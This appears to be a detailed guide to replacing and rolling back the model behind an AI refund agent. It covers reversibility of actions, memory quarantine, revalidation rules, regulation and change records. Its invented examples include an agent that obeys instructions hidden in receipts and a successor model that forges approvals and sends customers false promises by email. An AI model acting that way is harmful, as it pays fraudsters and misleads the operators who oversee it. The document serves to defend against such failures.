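In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. An ordinary agent failed all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. With the added system, the agent succeeded in two of three attempts using Gemini 2.5 Flash but in none of three using the newer GPT-5.4. Three attempts per model are too few to compare the models, but the failures show that a log of actions and a list of ways to reverse them don't guarantee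 recovery.

The system also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action. This would be dangerous for the refund agent because no tool can unsend an email, so a rollback report could leave out every false promise the successor made by email. The retailer should put any action without a known compensating action on a list for employees to examine.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how far the operator can reverse them. The refund agent examples are invented.

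| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Look up an order | Act alone |
| Restorable | Change an internal note after saving the old text | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Issue store credit that the retailer can cancel before use | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Pay a refund that only the customer can return | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Send one customer's address to another | Never act alone |

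They applied the classes to 536 tools. Of the 203 that can change something, they labeled 115 irreversible. These labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched. Some of the disagreement arose because the rules were unclear, for example about whether to count the chance that an outsider had already seen a change.

The classes also don't reflect how serious an action is. Waghmare and Sufi count any message sent to an outsider as irreversible, so under the suggested rule the refund agent couldn't ask a customer for a photo without approval. The retailer therefore has to consider both how much harm an action could do and whether the action can be reversed.

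In one of their recovery experiments, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A method that compared the original with both edits removed the agent's change and kept the later one. If both edits affected the same line, the method stopped and left the decision to a person. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

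The same could happen to the refund agent's memory. Suppose a customer reported a stolen card three days after the switch. If the team restores the memory from before the switch, that report disappears along with the successor's mistakes, and the incumbent may send money to the thief.

Restoring a paused task can also repeat actions the agent has already completed. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five widely used agent frameworks continue after an interruption and found that no two behaved alike. CrewAI repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph repeated recorded work after a forced crash. When several processes resumed the same paused approval in LangGraph at once, each carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations. A refund approved once would then be paid several times. A check in shared storage that let only one process use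 the approval fixed this problem.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that a recovery can repeat a payment or restore a withdrawn permission. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers include a rollback mechanism. Most research on recovery also concerns a single task that fails partway, whereas the retailer has to correct ten days of work that a model completed without reporting a failure.

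### A procedure for going back

The stopping rules from the canary should still apply after the full switch, with limits adjusted for the full number of tasks. The team should also write down rules for problems that numbers can't capture, such as letting any experienced employee pause payments by reporting a pattern of wrong decisions. One named person, with a deputy for nights and holidays, should then decide whether to go back, because waiting for a meeting would let the harm continue.

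At full traffic, a successor that wrongly paid one task in ten would make about 42 unauthorised refunds an hour. Over twelve hours of discussion, that would add up to about 500 refunds, worth about $22,500 at an average of $45 each. The gateway should therefore hold suspicious payments as soon as an alarm goes off, before anyone has found the cause.

The team also needs a saved bundle of everything that made up the old agent. It should include:

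- the model's dated name and all request settings, including those left at their defaults
- the prompts, tool definitions and harness version
- the memory format, embedder and search index
- the permissions, monitors and alarm thresholds

If the team leaves the thresholds out, the incumbent will run under alarms set for the successor. With the bundle ready, the retailer can go back in this order:

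1. Hold the successor's payments at the gateway, and stop giving it new cases.
2. Use the task ledger to settle payments whose outcome is unknown.
3. Restore the old bundle, and add any legitimate changes since the switch, such as a new returns policy.
4. Quarantine the memories that the successor wrote.
5. Run a short set of tests on the restored agent, then send it a small share of work before the rest.
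6. List the successor's actions, and decide which ones need compensation.

Quarantine means keeping entries out of the agent's normal memory until someone has checked them. The retailer can find these entries because it marks each one with the model that wrote it. New restrictions, such as those for a stolen card or a request not to phone, should stay in force during the check, but new permissions and general lessons should not. A false restriction may delay an honest customer, which is less harmful than paying a thief because of a false permission. Where possible, the team should check facts against the original conversations, because the incumbent may also misread the successor's notes.

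The list of actions should cover every payment, refusal and promise that the successor made in the ten days. A program can compare the payments with the policy, and employees can examine the doubtful ones. The retailer may decide to let customers keep small refunds that its own agent offered them. It should pay valid claims that the successor refused, and honour or correct the successor's promises. If the successor sent personal data to the wrong person, the retailer can't take the data back, but it can warn the affected customer and check whether the law requires it to report the disclosure.

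A team that goes back should keep what it has learned. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for returning to an earlier state while keeping a lesson about what went wrong. The retailer should let people decide whether to go back, but it can keep the lesson by adding the forged approvals to its regression suite. Otherwise, the next successor could fail in the same way.

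The team can rehearse the rollback in a copy of the system, after the successor has handled a simulated week of cases. These should include a false lesson, a stolen card, a payment without a reply and a reminder due on Friday. After the rollback, the false lesson should be gone, the card should still be blocked, and the customer should receive one payment and one reminder. The team should time each step and repeat the rehearsal when the harness changes.

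### When the old model is the wrong choice

OpenAI could return to the earlier GPT-4o because it controlled both versions. A customer can return to an earlier model only until the provider retires it. If the retailer completes its switch three days before the retirement date, it can roll back for only those three days. After that, it needs another model to fall back on, one it has already tested with the agent's prompts and tools.

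The incumbent may also have a known weakness. Suppose the retailer moved to the successor because the incumbent obeyed instructions hidden in receipts. Going back would stop the forged approvals but expose the agent to the older fraud again, perhaps after more people have learned how it works. Fraudsters might try to set off the alarms to bring the incumbent back. If the retailer has to use the incumbent, it can send every claim with an attachment to an employee.

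Sometimes the old model no longer fits the system around it. Anthropic's newer models, for example, need different requests and prompts:

- AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7* notes that this model rejects a reasoning setting that Opus 4.6 accepts.
- Anthropic advises developers to retune instructions about length for Opus 5, because it writes longer answers by default. With those new instructions, an older model might write too little.
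- Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that on most platforms Fable 5.2 rejects an earlier tool for operating a computer. If the agent consults a second model for advice, that model must also be Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2.

A complete bundle solves much of this for new cases, but open cases are harder. As with earlier Claude models, hidden reasoning carries over only from a model to its successor. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.1 can't read Fable 5.2's, so a case returned to Fable 5.1 can lose some of its reasoning. The retailer could let the successor finish some of these cases, with an employee approving each payment.

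### Fixing forward, cutting permissions or stopping

The retailer can go back to the previous model, fix the fault and keep the successor (rolling forward), restrict what the successor may do, or stop the agent.

| Option | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Go back | A serious fault in the successor, with a sound incumbent still available | The old model's weaknesses return |
| Roll forward | A known cause with a small, testable fix | A hurried fix can add another fault |
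| Reduce permissions | A fault limited to certain actions | Employees have to do more work |
| Stop | Serious harm, or records nobody can trust | Customers wait |

For minor harm, the retailer can estimate whether going back is worth the trouble. If the successor costs h′ dollars a day in errors, the incumbent costs h, a fix will take T days, and going back costs C, then going back is cheaper when

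(h′ − h) × T > C

In the example, the successor makes eight more unauthorised refunds a day than the incumbent. At $45 each, they cost an extra $360 a day, or $1,080 if a fix takes three days. If going back would cost $5,000 in staff time, the retailer should probably keep the successor and fix the fault, for example by having the gateway check every claimed approval against the ledger.

This calculation works only if the rate stays stable. If fraudsters share the trick, ten unauthorised refunds a day could become hundreds before the fix is ready, so the retailer should use the worst rate it considers plausible. It should not use the formula for harms it has decided never to weigh against money, such as leaks of sensitive data.

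Reducing permissions is often the best first response because it limits the harm while the team looks for the cause. But the restriction has to be narrow. If employees had to approve all 10,000 daily tasks at three minutes each, they would need 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 people. If only 1% of tasks involve a claimed approval, reviewing just those would take five hours a day. The team can broaden the restriction if it finds that the fault affects other cases.

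Researchers have proposed automating such limits. *POLAR* (2026) checks a series of tool calls before the agent makes them and looks for actions that could reverse them. But it does not simulate the complete result, so an operator would still need fixed limits on the actions that matter most.

The retailer should stop the agent completely if it is leaking personal data, or if the payment service's records don't match the ledger. In the second case, the team can't know what the agent has done, so it can't choose a sensible restriction. Stopping also does some harm, since 10,000 more customers would be waiting after one day. The retailer should have ready a plain automatic reply that acknowledges each claim without promising an amount or date, and a list of urgent cases for employees to handle first.

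## Who should approve the change, and when must the agent be revalidated?

The retailer has named a person who can order a rollback. It also needs someone to approve the successor, and a rule for when an approval stops being valid. An approval is based on tests of one model with one set of prompts, tools and permissions. When any of these changes, someone has to decide how much of the testing to repeat to revalidate the agent.

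### The strict rule

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a strict rule for AI agents in banks. When the version of an agent's model changes, the bank takes four steps:

1. Suspend the agent.
2. Discard its behavioural baseline and the recent live records that the bank was comparing with it.
3. Run the full validation again and build a new baseline.
4. Restart the agent only if it passes.

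They allow no waiver for agents in the top two of their three risk tiers.

The baseline is an average of the agent's written reasoning. Software turns the reasoning from each validation run into a vector, and the bank averages the vectors. It does the same with recent live runs and compares the two averages:

drift = 1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. If drift passes a threshold, a person reviews a sample of the reasoning, and if it passes 1.5 times the threshold, the bank suspends the agent. A new model may phrase its reasoning differently, so the old average could raise false alarms or, worse, give false reassurance.

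An agent's tier depends on a score:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. The tools score adds points for each tool, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for an irreversible action, up to a total of 20. The refund agent might score 5 for impact, 4 for autonomy because nobody reviews its routine payments, and 11 for tools (two lookups, email and payments). Its risk score would then be 16.4, just above the 15.2 at which the second tier begins. With an impact of 4, its risk score would be 14.0 and the ban on waivers would not apply. Whether this strict rule applies therefore depends on somebody's judgement. Narayanan and Nagaraj want the business owner to set the impact score and the chief risk officer to countersign it.

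The proposal has practical weaknesses. Many providers encrypt their models' reasoning, so an operator may have nothing to average, and the researchers acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. They tested the system on 17 simulated agents with artificial vectors, and did not test the rule about new versions. For a second-tier agent, they require a baseline of at least 200 runs. Even with no failures in 200 runs, the retailer's agent could still fail on up to about 1.5% of tasks, or 150 a day. They would also check such an agent's model version only once a day, so a redirected refund agent could handle 10,000 tasks before the next check.

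### Testing in proportion to risk

The alternative is to test continuously and to repeat more of the work when more is at stake. The retailer might use a scale like this:

| Change | What to repeat | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| None that anyone knows of | A small fixed set of cases, every day | Nobody, unless the results move |
| New wording in the prompt | The whole regression suite | The agent's owner |
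| New snapshot, same provider and permissions | The suite, replay and canary | An independent approver |
| New provider, or authority to pay larger refunds | All of these, plus privacy and security reviews | The independent approver and the head of payments |

This approach saves work, but someone has to judge the size of a change before seeing any results. Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to write briefly, for example, had looked harmless. The amount of testing should therefore depend more on the harm the agent could do than on how small the change looks. The OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, similarly notes in its framework for examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with drafts.

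The two approaches conflict mainly when the old model is no longer available or safe to use. In a planned migration, the retailer can keep the new model away from live payments until it passes, while the old model keeps serving customers.

### When there is no time to test

Suppose the retailer's model disappears overnight, as Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Under the strict rule, an untested substitute would stay offline until it had passed every test, and customers would have to wait. A company that runs many agents on one model would lose them all at once. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the failure of one agent blocked six others that depended on it and left ten working. If all 17 shared a model, the strict rule would suspend all of them when a new version replaced it.

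US bank regulators are more flexible about conventional models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that an urgent business need may justify using a model before validation is complete. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and choose suitable controls, such as restricting its use or watching it more closely. The retailer could let the substitute answer questions and pay refunds of up to $20, and make larger refunds wait. At full traffic, the worst possible loss would still be $200,000 a day. Using a substitute that passed its tests months earlier would be much safer than granting an exception in a hurry.

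Delaying an urgent security fix can be dangerous. Suppose the provider releases a snapshot that no longer obeys instructions hidden in receipts. The old snapshot may keep paying fraudsters if the retailer spends three weeks validating the new one, but the new one may fail on other tasks if the retailer switches at once. The retailer can avoid this choice by first sending every claim with an attachment to an employee, which protects it whichever model is running. It can then run the hidden-instruction and permission tests, start the canary, and finish the other tests by a fixed date.

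For the refund agent, the ban on waivers makes most sense if it covers only the authority to pay. In an emergency, a manager could let a partly tested model look up orders and pay very small refunds, but nobody could give it the full $200 limit until it had passed every test. Emergency approvals should also expire automatically. For example, the payment gateway can withdraw the model's authority to pay if the team hasn't finished the tests after seven days.

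### How GitLab changes models

GitLab sells software-development tools with AI features that run on other companies' models. Its *Model Migration Process* divides the work between a central AI Framework team and the teams that own each feature. The central team adds the new model to GitLab's gateway and checks that the infrastructure supports it. The feature teams adjust their prompts, run the evaluations, plan the rollout and respond to incidents. Product managers have a say in the rollout plan, but the feature teams only inform them about the evaluations.

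For each migration, the central team opens a record whose title gives the provider, model and version. The record lists the affected features, the required changes and any known changes in behaviour. Each feature has a named owner, an expected date and a link to its rollout plan. If the prompts need rewording, the team gives them a new version number. The guide gives the old example of moving from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, which requires version 2.0.0 of the prompt.

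The feature team then puts the new model behind a feature flag, a setting that turns it on for chosen users. The team starts with a small percentage of users, watches the results and expands gradually. If something goes wrong, the team turns the flag off. Once the model is stable, the team deletes the flag, and returning to the old model then takes more than changing a setting.

GitLab allows one to two weeks for a simple update from the same provider, and one to two months for a new provider or a version that breaks existing code. When a provider announces a retirement, the central team sets a deadline at least two to four weeks before the retirement date. With 60 days' notice, that leaves 32 to 46 days, which may be too short for a migration that needs one to two months.

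The process gives every task an owner and leaves a useful record, but it sets no general pass marks and requires no independent approval. The team that wants the new model also tests it and decides how fast to release it. That may be reasonable for a feature that suggests code to a programmer, who can reject it. The refund agent pays out money, so the retailer should add a separate approver.

The bank regulators' standard of "effective challenge" requires such a person to have relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get things changed. They also think the rigour of the review matters more than the reviewer's place in the organisation. A small retailer could therefore use its finance manager, with outside technical help, provided the manager can refuse the change and doesn't earn a bonus for finishing the migration on time.

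### Changes approved in advance

US medical-device law offers a way to settle some decisions early. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. In guidance for AI-enabled devices that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts:

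- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including the data, the performance measures and the results that count as a pass
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol controls the risks

The device has to stay within its intended use, and a change outside the plan may need a new application.

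This approach suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model on new scans. It is harder to apply to an agent that runs on another company's model, because the replacement may not exist when the manufacturer writes the plan. It is unsettled whether the FDA would accept "replace the model with the provider's next version" as a specific change, even with strict tests attached.

The retailer can copy the FDA's idea for its refund agent. It could authorise in advance any successor model from the same provider that keeps the same permissions, passes every test group and completes the canary. The approver would then only have to confirm that the team had met these conditions. Writing the conditions down before a deadline approaches also makes them harder to relax later.

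### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act likewise treats planned changes more leniently. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the Act's rules for high-risk AI, after a "substantial modification". This is a change made after the system is on the market or in service that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with those rules or alters its intended purpose.

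Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system or puts it into service under its own name, so an operator that builds its own agent may be the provider. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, explains that a company that only uses a high-risk system can also take on the provider's obligations by substantially modifying it.

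These obligations do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them as follows:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under existing EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An ordinary refund agent is probably not on the list of high-risk uses, but an agent that screens job applicants is. It is unsettled whether replacing the model in a high-risk agent counts as a substantial modification. The new model could serve the same purpose but be less accurate or less secure, and the operator might not know whether compliance had suffered until it tested the agent. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the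 AI Act*, a paper by the think tank CERRE. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk cover agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose, but the draft could still change.

An operator that expects its agent to be high-risk should therefore describe future model changes, and the tests for them, in its first conformity assessment. This makes it easier to argue that a later switch was planned, though a vague promise to upgrade may not be enough.

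### Bank rules leave agents out

Banks have long had to think about model changes, but the current US guidance doesn't cover agents. The Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026, and the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that the regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents.

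The OCC issued its framework for examiners on 4 November, calling AI "super intelligence" in line with an executive order. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may reassess each use after a material change, require approval at important stages, and review privacy again when the model or provider changes. It may also adapt its validation to models that a supplier updates continuously.

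These are suggestions, and neither document requires a bank to suspend or revalidate an agent whenever its model changes. Narayanan and Nagaraj's rule is therefore much stricter than current US guidance. Banks must still obey other laws, and regulators can act against unsafe practices even if the guidance doesn't cover them.

### What the provider owes and what only the operator can test

Contracts and published policies determine most of what an operator can demand from its model provider. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. That information need not include a list of everything the new version does worse than the old one.

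The retailer should ask for four things when it negotiates a contract:

- **Notice.** The staged rollout described earlier takes at least 30 days. With GitLab's safety margin of two to four weeks, that makes 44 to 58 days, so a 60-day notice leaves at most 16 days for all the tests.
- **Notes on behaviour.** These should cover changes in refusals, tool calls and default settings, known weaknesses, and changes to the safety filters around the model.
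- **Stable identifiers.** A dated name should always mean the same weights, and each reply should state which model produced it.
- **Overlap.** Both models should be available to the same account throughout the tests and rollout, and for some time afterwards in case the retailer has to go back.

A small retailer may get none of this beyond the standard terms. It can still favour providers with longer notice periods.

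A provider can't test whether the successor follows this retailer's returns policy, understands its customer notes or sets off its alarms, because it doesn't have the retailer's order database, payment limits or the employees who approve large refunds. Bank regulators recognise that suppliers may withhold their code, data and methods, but they still expect the bank to check that a purchased model suits its purpose. The retailer can use the provider's safety results to choose which successors to test, but it still needs results from its own tests.

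### The change record

The approver needs one document that shows what will change, what the team found and what could still go wrong. For the refund agent, it might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason and deadline | The old snapshot retires on 30 June; the switch must be complete by 9 June |
| What changes | Model snapshot and prompts; the tools, embedder and permissions stay the same |
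| Permitted actions | Pay less than $200 without approval; never pay a blocked card |
| Safety tests | No unauthorised refunds in 3,000 runs, so probably fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| Valid claims | 0.5 points worse than the incumbent, within the 2-point margin |
| New errors | 20 negative flips in 1,000 past cases, with the likely cause of each |
| Forecast | 15% of live cases will go to employees |
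| Memory and open cases | Every restriction matches the old memory; open cases stay with the incumbent |
| Monitors | New review threshold; 60 of 60 planted violations caught |
| Way back | Location of the saved bundle, date of the last rehearsal, and the day the old model disappears |
| Exceptions | Each skipped test, the reason, who accepted the risk and when the exception expires |
| Approval | Names, dates and the rollout stage that each approval covers |
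| Outcome | Live results beside the forecast, and any incidents |

The approver should sign off on one stage of the rollout at a time. The record should also include any refusal and the reasons for it, so that the next team doesn't propose the same model without fixing the fault.

The record is useful only if the agent that runs is the one the approver saw. Narayanan and Nagaraj recommend storing a hash of the approved prompt, a short code computed from the text that changes if the text is edited. Before each run, the harness computes the live prompt's hash and suspends the agent if the two hashes differ. The retailer can protect its tool definitions and settings the same way. It can't compute a hash of a closed model's weights, so it has to rely on the model's dated name and the daily fixed cases. It should keep the record and the agent's logs where neither the agent nor the team that runs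 it can alter them.
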